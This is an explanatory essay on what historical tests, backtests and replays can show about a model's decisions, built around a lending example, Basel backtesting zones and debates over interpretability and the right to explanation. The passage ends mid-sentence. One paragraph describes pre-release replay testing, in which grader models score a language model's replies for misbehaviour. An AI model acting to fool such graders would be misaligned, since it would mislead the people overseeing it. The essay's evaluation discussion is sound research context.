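# Whether Testing a Model on Historical Inputs Can Establish Confidence in Its Decisions

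## What a historical test measures

Banks, hospitals, investment firms and software companies use statistical and machine-learning models to make decisions, or to guide the people who make them. Before relying on a model, they usually give it a *historical test*, which is any test that runs a model on past inputs and scores its outputs. In the most common form, the outcome of each past case is on record, and the score is how often the model's answer matches it. The organisation treats a score such as 95% accuracy as a reason to let the model handle new cases. People disagree about how strong this reason is and what exactly it justifies.

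Splitting data into one part for training and another for testing is among the most basic practices in machine learning. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Hardt, 2025) describes it as the "one simple trick" that the field depends on.

### How the score comes about

The split exists because a model can do very well on the cases it learned from and still be useless on new ones. A model that simply stored every loan file in its training data along with the outcome would score 100% on those files but have no basis for judging a new applicant. *Supervised Classification* (2017) calls the error rate measured on training cases the "apparent error" and describes relying on it as a major mistake that practitioners still make, because the estimate is too optimistic. Developers can avoid this mistake with a *held-out test*, which uses past cases they kept out of the training data.

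*Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018) sets out the usual steps. The developer divides the available cases at random, typically two thirds for training and one third for testing. The learning algorithm fits the model to the training cases. The developer then runs the model on the test cases with the outcomes removed and compares its predictions with the true outcomes. After scoring the model, the developer no longer needs to withhold the test cases and may train a final version on all the data. The model in use is therefore often similar, but not identical, to the one tested. Developers generally accept this, since more data should make the final version a little better.

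Suppose a lender builds a model to predict whether a borrower will repay, and tests it on 10,000 past loans it was not trained on. The results look like this.

| | Borrower repaid | Borrower defaulted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model predicted repayment | 8,640 | 360 | 9,000 |
| Model predicted default | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |
| Total | 8,780 | 1,220 | 10,000 |

The model correctly predicts 8,640 repayments and 860 defaults, so 9,500 of its predictions, or 95%, are right. Because most borrowers repay, predicting repayment for every loan would have been right 87.8% of the time. The model improves on that by 7.2 percentage points.

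The same table shows, however, that the model caught 860 of the 1,220 borrowers who defaulted, or about 70%. Of the 1,000 borrowers it would have turned away, 140 repaid. Accuracy gives equal weight to missing a default and rejecting a borrower who would have repaid. A lender probably would not, since a default can cost far more than losing a good customer.

One more figure does not show up in the table at all. Among the 10,000 borrowers are 200 with irregular income, such as seasonal workers and people who drive taxis, and the model is right about only 100 of them. For these borrowers it does no better than a coin toss. They make up 2% of the test, though, so the headline number hardly moves: without them, accuracy would be 95.9%. (The 10,000 are also all people to whom the lender actually gave a loan, so the test contains nothing about the applicants it refused.)

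### Random splits, later periods, backtests and replays

So far the lender has drawn its test loans at random, so the training and test sets both contain loans from every year, and the model is tested on cases from the same months it learned from. In use, it will assess next year's loans. An *out-of-time test* comes closer to that situation. It is a held-out test in which the developer trains the model on earlier cases and tests it on later ones. The HKMA's *Validating Risk Rating Systems under the IRB Approach* (2018), an edition that Hong Kong's banking supervisor has since replaced, distinguishes "out-of-sample" validation, on observations that the developers did not use, from "out-of-time" validation, on observations "not contemporary with the data used for developing the rating system".

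*CredWise* (2026), a paper on credit-risk assessment, splits loans from the US platform Lending Club by year. The training data are about 1.12 million loans from 2007 to 2016. The loans from 2017 were used for validation during development, and 56,311 loans from 2018 were used for the final test. The default rate was 19.70% in the training years, 23.12% in 2017 and 15.75% in 2018. A rule that predicts repayment for every loan would therefore have been about 77% accurate on the 2017 loans and about 84% accurate on the 2018 loans. Because accuracy can change when the rule does not, readers need to know which cases an accuracy figure was measured on.

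How much the choice of split matters seems to depend on the test day. *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?* (2026) compares the two designs for three models that predict whether a user will click. It measures performance by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen click above a randomly chosen non-click. On the test day closest to the training period, the random split gave an AUC about 0.014 higher for all three models. Across the four test days, the difference ranged from 0.0157 in favour of the random split to 0.0042 against it. With a second starting date, the difference on the nearest test day almost vanished. Random splits often overstate a model's performance, but the amount varies too much to correct by subtracting a standard figure.

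Splitting by date can also put the same loan in both the training data and the test data, because many datasets record each loan month after month. In the loan data that *Auditing Identity and Timing Signals in Operational Logs* (2026) examines, 75% of loans had rows on both sides of a date split. This overlap is realistic if the lender wants to monitor its existing borrowers. If it wants to assess new borrowers, some of the score may come from what the model learned about particular loans, so the lender needs to split by borrower as well as by date.

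A *backtest*, finance's version of the historical test, scores what a model would have predicted or done at past dates against what then happened. The Basel Committee's *Sound practices for backtesting counterparty credit risk models* (2010), guidance from the body that sets international standards for bank supervision, defines it as the quantitative comparison of a model's forecasts with "realised values". The tester picks a past date, calibrates the model only on data that existed by then, issues a forecast, and checks it at the end of the forecast period. For a two-week forecast starting on 1 January, that would be 15 January. The tester then repeats the process from a later date, updating the model as often as the bank would in real use. The main difference from an out-of-time test with a single cut is that a backtest can test the updating routine as well as the model.

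The ban on later data also covers the later outcomes of earlier loans. If the lender backtests from January 2019, it cannot train on the final outcome of a three-year loan from 2018, because nobody knew that outcome in January 2019. Researchers call the use of such information in a test leakage, and it inflates the score.

Backtests also make it harder to say how many cases a test contains. If each forecast ends before the next begins, the bank can treat the results as independent, but it will have few of them if the forecast period is long. Overlapping forecasts give the bank more results, but the Basel Committee notes that neighbouring forecasts tend to fail together, so the extra results may not make it easier to tell a good model from a bad one. A thousand forecasts that all start on one day have the same problem, because the result then depends largely on what the market was doing that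 day.

A *replay* is the newest of these designs and differs most from the others. The tester feeds recorded inputs from real use to a new model to see how it responds. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers at OpenAI do this with language models, the systems behind chatbots. They take conversations that users had with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user message, and have the unreleased model write the next reply. A separate model then grades the replies for various kinds of misbehaviour, and the researchers use the share of bad replies to forecast how often the new model will misbehave after release.

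A replay uses inputs from past conversations, but it has no recorded outcomes for the new model's replies. The user in the record was answering a different model's reply, so we can't know from the log what they would have written back to the new one. A bank can use its records to check whether a model was right about a loan, but a replay relies on a grader's judgment, and any error by the grader becomes an error in the score. Williams and colleagues have a later check, because they run the same graders on real conversations after the release and compare the rates.

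### Three things to be confident about

Suppose a taxi driver whose income changes every month applies to the lender for a loan, and the model predicts that she will default. The loan officer, who has the model's test results, might want to be confident of any of three things, which are easy to confuse.

She might care about the model's *aggregate performance*, which is its score averaged over a whole batch of cases. The test measured this as an error rate, and the model was wrong about 5% of the loans.

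The loan officer might care whether the model is right about this applicant, but the test results are hard to interpret because they include several accuracy figures. The model was right about 95% of all borrowers, 86% of those it predicted would default, and 50% of those with irregular income. All three figures are correct and the taxi driver belongs to all three groups, but the table does not indicate which group the loan officer should use. This one loan will either go bad or not. *Supervised Classification* makes the related point that with a single test case, the estimated error rate is always 0 or 1.

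Or she might care about the reasons for the decision, meaning which features of the application the model used and how it used them. The model may have relied on the driver's debts being high for her earnings, or on a pattern in postcodes. The score cannot distinguish between the two because, as *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) points out, the common metrics need only the predictions and the true answers. Two models that gave the same 10,000 answers would both score 95%, even if they reached those answers in different ways.

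A model can be right about a borrower for a silly reason, or wrong about her for a sensible one. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) makes a related distinction between trusting a model to behave reasonably once in use and trusting a prediction enough to act on it. Lipton adds that a person deciding whether to hand over control may care about which cases a model gets right as well as how many. Relying on a model adds little risk if it fails only where humans also fail, but people have a reason to keep watching one that fails on cases they find easy.

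Supervisors also treat these matters separately. In its guide to internal models, the ECB (2026), which supervises the euro area's largest banks, expects banks to measure how well a machine-learning model generalises to data independent of the training data. For models whose workings are not straightforward, it also expects tools that show how much each key risk driver contributed to each prediction, which a bank could lack even if it fully met the first expectation.

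Hardly anyone denies that a careful historical test shows something about a model's error rate. Most of the dispute is over how much a good score supports conclusions about a single decision, the reasons behind it, and cases that have not happened yet.

### When a score carries over

Even for the error rate, the lender needs assumptions to infer from 95% accuracy on the tested loans that the model will be about 95% accurate on future ones. The tested and future loans must be independent draws from the same population, and the tested loans must have played no part in building the model.

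The test loans and next year's loans come from the *same population* if both are like random draws from a single pool of every loan the model will ever have to judge. If next year's borrowers come from a different pool, for example because the lender has started advertising to taxi drivers, the 10,000 test loans are a poor guide to them. The loans are *independent* if the way one turns out gives no information about another beyond what the pool already implies. Ten thousand loans to workers at the same factory would be far from independent, because they may all default together if the factory closes.

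A developer can break the condition about building the model even while keeping the test loans out of the training data, for example by trying twenty versions on the test and keeping the one with the lowest error. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) explains that this version's test error will understate its true error, "sometimes substantially", because the choice of model depends on the test data.

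If all of this holds, the lender can estimate the model's accuracy without knowing how the model works. *No Free Delivery Service* (2024) stresses that a test on an independent sample from the target population requires no further assumptions about the model, which can be a two-line formula or a neural network that nobody understands; only the sample size limits how far the score is likely to be from the true value. But the paper is also clear that the condition concerns how people collected the data. Nothing guarantees that they collected it from the right population, and the lender's 95% score cannot show whether they did.

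Time makes the assumption harder to satisfy. In *Toward a Taxonomy of Trust for Probabilistic Machine Learning* (2021), Broderick, Gelman and colleagues discuss seven studies of small loans in developing countries and observe that all studies happen in the past, while the decisions that rely on them happen in the future. An out-of-time test helps a little because it shows how well the model performed when moved from an earlier period to a later one, but the lender cares about the move to the next period.

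People who accept all of this still disagree about whether a historical test is enough. Some hold that a measured record on a fair sample is sufficient, and that a model that scored 95% needs no further explanation. Others, including Ribeiro and colleagues, hold that anyone about to act on a particular decision needs to see the reasons for it, whatever the model's average accuracy. A third position is that a past test supports only a conditional claim, which is valid as long as other evidence shows that its conditions hold. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) is close to this position, since it combines back-testing with a review of the model's design and continued monitoring.

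## The view that a measured record is enough

People who think a measured record is enough often cite medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for decades before anyone knew how it worked. They have prescribed lithium to stabilise mood for more than half a century, and its mechanism is still uncertain. Few people think patients should have gone without these drugs until somebody could explain them.

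On this view, a lender whose model was right about 95% of a fair sample of loans is in much the same position as the doctor. It knows how well the model works, even if it never finds out why.

### What the numbers guarantee

The lender's 95% comes from 10,000 loans. What it wants to know is the model's true accuracy, meaning the share of predictions the model would get right across the whole pool those loans came from. The two figures will differ a little by the luck of the draw. Hoeffding's inequality, which the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963, limits how far apart they are likely to be. For n independent cases drawn at random from the pool,

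P(|test accuracy − true accuracy| ≥ t) ≤ 2 · exp(−2nt²)

The left-hand side is the chance that the test accuracy differs from the true accuracy by t or more. The upper limit on this chance shrinks quickly as n grows. One loan can move the average by only one part in 10,000, so the average can be far off only if many independent loans happen to shift it in the same direction.

To get a margin at 95% confidence, the lender sets the right-hand side to 0.05 and solves for t to get t = √(ln 40 / 2n). With 10,000 loans, t is about 0.0136, so the true accuracy is within about 1.4 percentage points of 95%, or between 93.6% and 96.4%. (The confidence level and the model's score are both 95% by coincidence.) The confidence level describes the procedure, meaning that if the lender drew many fresh samples and calculated the interval each time, at least 95% of the intervals would contain the true accuracy.

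The margin is conservative because it has to hold whatever the true accuracy is. Scores vary less from sample to sample for a model that is right 95% of the time than for one that is right half the time. The usual textbook approximation takes this into account and puts the margin for the more accurate model at about 0.4 points. Halving the margin takes four times as many loans, and with only 100 loans Hoeffding's margin would be almost 14 points.

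A different calculation helps when a test turns up no failures. Suppose the model returned a prediction in all 10,000 tests, but the lender worries that it will sometimes fail to do so. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The lender finds the value of p that makes this chance 5%. Since ln 0.05 is close to −3, that value is about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three. Here it is 3/10,000, so the lender can say with 95% confidence that the model fails to return a prediction on fewer than about 1 loan in 3,300. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million cases without a failure, which makes very low failure rates hard to establish from a measured record.

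An auditor who doesn't know how the model works can do both calculations with only a list of predictions and outcomes, as long as the test meets the sampling conditions described earlier.

Lipton writes that if trust is simply confidence that a model will perform well, then a sufficiently accurate model is already trustworthy and interpretability "would serve no purpose". But Lipton thinks people mean more than this by trust. A police force might trust a model to forecast crime accurately and still not trust it to account for racial bias in its training data.

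### Reliable processes

The philosophical version of the argument comes from reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if it results from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Alvin Goldman, who developed the theory, illustrates it with an espresso machine. If a reliable machine makes a good cup today, the next cup will probably be good too, but a good cup from a bad machine is luck and gives no reason to expect another.

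Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, apply this view to computer simulations, which can run through far more steps than any human could check. If scientists had to check every step before believing a result, they could believe hardly any. Durán and Formanek argue that scientists have good grounds for believing a simulation's results when the simulation is a reliable process, one that gives trustworthy results most of the time. They call this position computational reliabilism.

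It is easy to read this as permission to go by the score alone, but Durán and Formanek want more than that. Goldman's theory does not require the believer to show that the process is reliable. Durán and Formanek do want researchers to have reasons for thinking so, and they discuss four sources of them:

- verification and validation, which check that the program solves its equations correctly and that its results match measurements
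- robustness analysis, which looks for results that differently built models share
- the history of successes and failures of the techniques used
- the knowledge of experts

For robustness, they describe two simulations of an epidemic in Italy, one representing individual people and the other linked populations. The epidemic peaked at nearly the same time in both, but it affected 5% to 10% more of the population in the second.

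The lender's held-out test is a form of validation, so it falls under the first of these sources. Durán and Formanek consider that source stronger than expert knowledge, which can be idiosyncratic. They admit that they cannot say where the chain of justification ends, since each checking method needs support too.

Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extends the position to machine learning and relies even less on the measured record alone. On this account, good technical performance is necessary but not sufficient. The model should also fit what scientists know about its subject, and its results should survive debate and replication.

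Durán's main example is a neural network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 to sort more than 1,850 ID photos into criminals and non-criminals. It reached an AUC of 0.954, much better than chance, though Durán interprets this as roughly 95% accuracy, which is not quite what AUC measures. When Wu and Zhang retrained the network on randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which they offered as evidence that the original result was not due to overfitting. Durán argues that however accurate the network is, it gives no grounds for believing that a particular person is a criminal, because it has no connection to anything researchers know about crime.

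A defender of the record could reply that the test was at fault. Durán also doubts that the network would do as well on a larger and more varied set of photos, and a new test could settle that. But Durán's main claim is that even a faultless test would not be enough. This disagreement seems real, but it is narrower than it looks, because Durán allows that there can later be good reason to believe a model with no theory behind it. If the model proposes a drug, for example, researchers may come to believe in the drug once they have fitted it into what they know about the disease and shown its worth in clinical trials, which are themselves a measured record.

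### Formulas against experts

A long series of comparisons between formulas and experts also supports the view. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies in which clinicians and statistical rules used the same information to predict the same outcomes, such as whether a prisoner would stay out of jail on parole. The clinicians did not predict more accurately than the rules in any of the studies, even though many of the rules were not the best possible. A later review of studies in which the clinicians had extra information, such as interviews, still found no evidence in their favour.

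Rufus Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* quotes the preface Meehl added in 1996. By then there were 136 studies comparing clinical and statistical prediction in many fields, and no more than 5% of them favoured the clinician.

These results are a problem for anyone who treats a fluent explanation as a sign of a good prediction. Clinicians can usually give reasons for their predictions, and if that ability made them more accurate, it should have shown up somewhere in the 136 studies. The results are weaker support for models that nobody can understand, because most of the rules studied were linear, meaning they added up a few facts about the person, each with a weight that anyone could read. The studies are therefore good evidence that a tested rule can replace expert judgement, but little evidence on whether the rule may be opaque.

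### The Basel traffic-light test

Bank supervisors formally require a measured record. Banks must hold capital against trading losses, and some use their own models to calculate how much. One output of such a model is *value-at-risk* (VaR), here the loss that the bank should exceed on only 1 trading day in 100. The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach* requires the bank to compare each day's VaR with that day's result over 250 trading days, or about a year. Any day when the loss exceeded the VaR is called an exception.

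Up to four exceptions put the model in the green zone, five to nine in the amber zone (yellow in older versions), and ten or more in the red zone. The bank's capital requirement includes a multiplier that is 1.50 in the green zone, between 1.70 and 1.92 in amber, and 2.00 in red. The supervisor may also ban a model in the red zone. Nobody has to look inside the model to place it in a zone.

The bank counts exceptions twice, once using its actual profit or loss and once using what it would have made or lost if it had kept the previous evening's positions unchanged, which is closer to what the model forecast. It uses the larger count. It leaves out fees, because steady fee income could hide a problem with the model, and it counts a day with missing figures as an exception.

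Suppose the model is correct, so that each day has a 1% chance of an exception regardless of the other days. The chance of exactly k exceptions in 250 days is then C(250, k) × 0.01ᵏ × 0.99²⁵⁰⁻ᵏ, where C(250, k) is the number of ways to pick k days out of 250. For no exceptions, this is 0.99²⁵⁰, or 8.1%. The chances for zero to four exceptions, which make up the green zone, add up to 89.22%. The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* includes the same calculation for models that are wrong, which gives their chances of landing in each zone.

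| Share of days on which losses really stay within the forecast | Green | Amber | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% (correct model) | 89.22% | 10.75% | 0.03% |
| 98% | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 97% | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 95% | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

The test is good at catching very inaccurate models, and it rarely puts correct ones in the red zone, but it is much worse at catching moderately inaccurate ones. If losses exceed the forecast twice as often as they should, the model still has a 44% chance of a green result. The Basel Committee acknowledges that no single cut-off would rarely reject correct models and also rarely accept wrong ones, so it has an amber zone, where the bank can present more information.

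Someone who trusts records would say that the only problem is that 250 days is too short. With 2,500 days, a cut-off at 36 exceptions would separate the 99% model from the 98% model, with roughly a 2% chance of misclassifying either one. But over those ten years of trading, the bank's positions and the markets will have changed a lot. The calculation also treats the days as independent, whereas a crisis can produce several exceptions in one week.

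Supervisors also look beyond the number of exceptions. The Basel Committee requires the bank to document an explanation for each one. A trading desk that wants to use an internal model must also pass a *profit-and-loss attribution test*, which compares the risk model's daily results with those from the bank's main pricing systems. If the correlation between the two falls below 0.70, or their distributions differ too much, the desk cannot use the model. One purpose of this test is to catch models that leave out important sources of risk, since such a model could produce no exceptions in a quiet year.

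The rules that apply in 2026 depend on the country. The multipliers above belong to the Fundamental Review of the Trading Book, the newer Basel standard for market risk. Banks in the EU remain under the older rules until 1 January 2027, according to A&O Shearman's *Delegated Regulation delaying application date*. Reuters' *EU delays bank risk capital framework by three years, awaiting US, standards* reported in June that the European Commission plans three years of temporary adjustments to the new standard after that date, and that EU governments or the European Parliament could still veto them. The Commission expects Britain to apply the part on internal models from 2028, and notes that the US published a new proposal in March 2026 with no clear start date.

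The older Basel standard uses the same three zones, but its multiplier rises from 3 in green to 4 in red, according to AcadiFi's *How does VaR backtesting work under Basel*, a page for exam candidates. The two sets of multipliers are not comparable because they apply to different measures of risk.

A bank can also avoid the test by using the standardised approach, which replaces the bank's own model with the regulator's formula. *Already under FRTB, some banks hope for modelling reprieve* (Wood, 2026) reports that Bank of Montreal and UBS, which the new rules already cover, have both done this. *FRTB revamp won't restore models to past glory, risk managers say* (Wilkes, 2026) reports that risk managers expect a US-inspired reform to increase the use of internal models only slightly.

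### Replies to the demand for reasons

Suppose the loan officer says that she cannot turn down the taxi driver without knowing why the model predicted a default. People who hold this view would reply that rejecting an opaque model can mean giving the decision to a person whose reasoning is also opaque and whose error rate nobody has measured. A doctor who adjusts a treatment for a patient's age and other illnesses, for example, often goes beyond anything that trials have tested. She relies on associations that she may not be able to put into words, and an equally qualified colleague might decide differently. Lipton observes that the explanations people give for their decisions are unlikely to show how their brains reached them.

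They also point out that convincing explanations have done a lot of harm in medicine. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy on the theory that removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return. Trials eventually showed that the theory was false. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A. The organisers stopped it early because more of them were getting cancer and dying than in the control group. About half of the drugs that enter phase III trials, the large trials before approval, fail there, though nearly all of them presumably had a plausible explanation of why they should work.

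Insisting on reasons can also lead to more errors. If a model that the loan officer could follow were right 94% of the time, choosing it over the 95% model would mean about 100 more wrong predictions in every 10,000 loans. In medicine, the extra errors would include missed diagnoses. This argument holds only if the understandable model is less accurate, which the lender would have to check. It also depends on people using the more accurate model well. Doctors who misread or ignore an unexplained prediction may help their patients less, so a hospital would do better to run a trial that measures patient outcomes than to rely on the model's accuracy alone.

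A harder objection to answer comes from a well-known model for predicting deaths from pneumonia, which Lipton discusses. The model predicted a lower risk of death for patients with asthma than for other patients. This was correct on the hospital records, because doctors had treated the asthmatic patients more aggressively. But if a hospital had used the model to decide who needed urgent care, those patients might have lost the treatment that was keeping them alive.

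Critics say this is why somebody needs to look inside a model. Defenders reply that predicting deaths under the usual care is a different task from deciding who needs that care, and that good results on the first are no evidence about the second. They want regulators to approve a model only for the task on which someone has measured its accuracy, much as they approve a drug for particular conditions, and to keep checking it afterwards. The rule is reasonable, but it depends on someone noticing that the two tasks differ, and the error rate on past patients did not reveal the difference.

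The loan officer can likewise stop using the model for taxi drivers based on its record alone, without knowing what it does with their applications. The model was right about only 100 of the 200 borrowers with irregular income, and Hoeffding's inequality puts its true accuracy for that group within about 10 points of 50%. But she had to think of checking that group, and looking at the model's reasons might have led her to do so sooner.

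The argument also assumes that new cases will resemble the tested ones. Durán illustrates the danger with IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments. It had some success in the US, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its outputs matched local doctors' judgement. The recorded outcome must also be the one people care about. Wu and Zhang's labels recorded whether someone was wanted or convicted, which depends on the police and the courts as well as on what the person did.

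Finally, a guarantee about an average is more useful to the lender, which makes thousands of loans and can absorb the mistakes, than to the taxi driver, who has made only one application.

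## The view that each decision needs its own reasons

Suppose the lender refuses the taxi driver's application. If she asks why, the 95% accuracy figure is no answer. It describes how the model did on 10,000 other people's loans, and it would be the same if she earned twice as much. The lender could quote it just as well to every applicant it accepts. People who hold that each decision needs its own reasons think the lender owes her grounds that concern her own application, and that a hospital owes the same to a patient whose treatment it withholds on a model's advice. (Courts face a related problem when someone offers statistics about a group as proof about one of its members.)

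Supporters of this view have different worries. Some want reasons so they can spot faulty models. Others think the stakes are too high to rely on a model nobody can follow. Still others think people can't challenge a decision without knowing what it was based on. A model that satisfies one of these groups may not satisfy the others.

### Faults that a good score can hide

Ribeiro and colleagues argue that trust in a model cannot rest on held-out accuracy alone. They mention a medical dataset in which patients' ID numbers happened to be strongly linked to the outcome the model had to predict. A model could score well by using the ID, and testing on held-out patients would not reveal this, because they come from the same flawed dataset. An explanation listing the ID among the reasons for a prediction would make the problem obvious.

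They also trained a classifier to tell online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It classified 94% of held-out posts correctly. The reasons for one prediction showed that it had relied on the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. Removing the message headers did not solve the problem, because the classifier then relied on the names of people who posted often.

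A test on posts from another source would probably have exposed the classifier too, but somebody would first have had to suspect that the source mattered. Ribeiro and colleagues say the problem was not evident from the raw data or the predictions. Their example shows that a classifier can score 94% while relying on very bad reasons, but it doesn't show how often this happens. Researchers have since studied that question in experiments on hidden shortcuts.

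This argument does not require the model itself to be simple. Ribeiro and colleagues propose a method called LIME, which produces a *post-hoc explanation*, meaning an account of the output that a separate method gives after the fact. For the taxi driver, it would work roughly like this:

1. The program makes many altered copies of her application, each with some of the details changed or removed.
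2. It runs the lender's model on every copy and records the outputs.
3. It gives more weight to the copies that are most like her real application.
4. It fits a simple formula to the results, using only a handful of features.

The formula's weights are the explanation. They might show, for example, that her recent income counted heavily against her and her years of driving counted slightly in her favour. In mathematical terms, LIME chooses the explanation g that minimises

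L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

Here f is the lender's model, and πₓ measures how close each copy is to her application x. L is g's error in reproducing the model's outputs near x, and Ω(g) penalizes complexity. The explanation only has to match the model for applications like hers, and it may be quite wrong about other people's. Ribeiro and colleagues accept that there may be no simple, faithful explanation if the model behaves in a complicated way even among similar applications.

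They suggest judging a whole model by inspecting the explanations for a small, varied selection of its predictions. If reasons serve only to find faults, then the lender can look at a few dozen cases before it starts using the model and never give the taxi driver any reasons.

*Continuous verification holds key to keeping AI on track* (Leebaert, 2026), an opinion piece on the finance site Risk.net, calls for checks on every decision. According to its summary, "decision-by-decision testing" will help users trust AI's judgement calls. But testing a decision does not provide a reason for it. A lender could have a second model check every refusal and still be unable to tell applicants why it refused them.

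### High stakes and models that people can follow

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that organisations should use interpretable models, rather than post-hoc explanations of black boxes, when a decision can seriously affect someone's life. Rudin uses "black box" to mean a model that is too complicated for anyone to understand or that its owner keeps secret. An interpretable model is restricted in form so that people can follow it. What counts as interpretable depends on the field, but a short list of rules is a typical example.

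Rudin's main objection is that a post-hoc explanation must be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the model perfectly, the lender could use it in place of the model. If the explanations agree with the model 90% of the time, a tenth of them are wrong, and the taxi driver can't tell whether hers is one of them. She asked for a reason because she could learn too little about her own case from an average over other people's, but the reliability of the reason she received is also known only as an average.

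An explanation can also predict the model's outputs well while using different features than the model does. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a formula that included race and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. But race is correlated with age and criminal history in the data, so a formula containing race could reproduce many of the scores even if COMPAS never used race. Rudin thinks it entirely possible that COMPAS does not depend on race beyond those correlations. If so, a defendant told that the tool scored him as high-risk because he was black would have been misinformed about how his score was calculated.

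COMPAS also illustrates why Rudin considers complexity a risk. The calculation needs more than 130 pieces of information. If 1% of the entries are wrong, the chance that a form has no mistakes is 0.99¹³⁰, or about 27%, so nearly three quarters of forms contain at least one. Even a model with a good score on past cases can misjudge someone whose form is wrong. COMPAS also leaves out how serious the current crime is, so judges have to consider that themselves. Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this, but could see it with a transparent model.

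People who defend relying on test results warn that a model people can understand may make more mistakes. Rudin argues that the difference in accuracy is usually small when the data are tables with meaningful columns. When Rudin's team worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms they tried on a fixed dataset differed in performance by at most 1%. Understanding the results helped the team correct errors in the data, which improved the predictions more than the choice of algorithm did.

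Rudin also compares COMPAS with a machine-learning model that consists of three rules. It predicts an arrest within two years if the person is

- a man aged 18 to 20,
- aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, or
- of any age with more than three.

For everyone else it predicts no arrest. Its rates of correct and mistaken predictions on data from Broward County, Florida, were similar to those of COMPAS. Rudin and Carlson (2019) go further in *The Secrets of Machine Learning*, claiming that developers can "pretty much always" find an accurate model that is also interpretable.

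This is good evidence for the lender, whose data are also in a table. It is weaker for models that work with images or text, where Rudin accepts that deep learning has big advantages and that interpretability is harder to define. Rudin also states that no high-stakes application has yet turned out to need a black box. That is one researcher's experience, though it covers healthcare, criminal justice, energy and finance.

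The three rules also show a limit of interpretable models. A 19-year-old man can see exactly why the model predicted that he would be arrested, but the reason is a statistic about how often other men his age were arrested. He can at least see that and object to it.

Rudin considers two possible laws. One would ban a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. The other, which is weaker, would require organisations that introduce black boxes to report the accuracy of interpretable alternatives. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes a version in which the organisation using a black box would have to prove that no interpretable model is about as accurate. The paper predicts that black boxes would then rarely, if ever, make high-stakes decisions. All of these proposals need a historical test to compare the models, so Rudin objects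 to relying on the test alone.

### Reasons as a means of challenging a decision

Neither argument so far gives the taxi driver herself a claim to anything. In *The Right to Explanation* (2021), the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argues that the driver does have a claim. On the theory of rights Vredenburgh uses, people have a right to a protection if it guards an important and widely shared interest that is under threat, does so better than the alternatives, and imposes only tolerable burdens.

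Vredenburgh calls the interest at stake here informed self-advocacy. People need to be able to have a say in the rules that govern them, plan their lives to meet those rules, and get mistakes or unfair treatment put right. This matters most in institutions that have power over people who can't realistically avoid them.

Vredenburgh describes the case of Kyle Behm, who applied for several low-skilled jobs in 2012 and 2013 and got none of them. The applications included personality tests, and a friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest result. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. Most people in his position don't have a lawyer for a father and would not have known how to respond to a "red" score. Vredenburgh concludes that applicants need to know why an employer considers a feature relevant, because otherwise they can't tell whether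 its use is objectionable.

Vredenburgh would require the lender to give a high-level description of its rules and the reasons for having them, along with general information about what people can do to meet them. The lender would not have to trace how the model processed this one application. Experts could help applicants understand the information for free. The lender could keep its complex model and describe it with a simpler set of rules that gives similar outputs.

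Rudin would object to that last step because the simpler rules would sometimes misdescribe the model. Vredenburgh accepts rules that are only approximately true, since they are meant to let people plan and complain. An engineer might not want to use them to find a bug, but they may be accurate enough for people to notice that a rule is unfair.

An Australian welfare algorithm supports Vredenburgh's claim that general rules can be enough. It looked for people who had earned too much in some fortnight to qualify for the benefits they received, and it estimated fortnightly income by dividing yearly income evenly across the year. Suppose someone earned 26,000 dollars between January and June, then lost her job and claimed benefits. The algorithm would calculate that she had earned about 1,000 dollars in every fortnight, including those in which she earned nothing, and might send her a demand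 for repayment. Anyone with seasonal work who knows the general method can see the problem without the details of her file. The method works well enough for people with steady wages that its overall accuracy could look respectable.

Taylor (2023) argues in *Explanation and The Right to Explanation* that the explanations people have good reason to want are difficult or even impossible to extract from automated systems, and recommends judging the systems by their outcomes instead. This is closer to the view that a record of measured performance is enough, although the outcomes that matter could include fairness as well as accuracy.

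### What the taxi driver could do with a reason

The lender could send the taxi driver one of two letters. The first says that its model is right 95% of the time. The second says that her average income over the last three months, 1,300 a month, is too low for the amount she wants to borrow.

She can't do much with the first letter. Even if she could verify the 95% figure, she would not know from it whether the lender had used the right information about her.

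With the second letter, she can check the 1,300 against her bank statements, in case someone typed 1,300 instead of 3,100. If the figure is correct, she can point out that January to March is the quiet season for taxis and that she earns an average of 2,400 a month over the year. She would then be disputing the lender's rule, and the lender might agree to look at a full year. If it refuses, she knows that she could ask for a smaller loan or apply again in the autumn.

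The model's poor record on irregular incomes would help her more than the 95% figure would, because she could use it to argue that the lender shouldn't rely on the model for people like her. But it would not reveal the typing error.

The second letter is useful only if it is true. Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, written for the US standards institute NIST, separate the accuracy of a decision from the accuracy of its explanation. The model could be right that the driver would default while the letter gives a reason the model never used, and an accurate letter could accompany a wrong prediction. The four principles, which the report recommends for systems that are meant to be explainable rather than for all AI, translate easily to her case:

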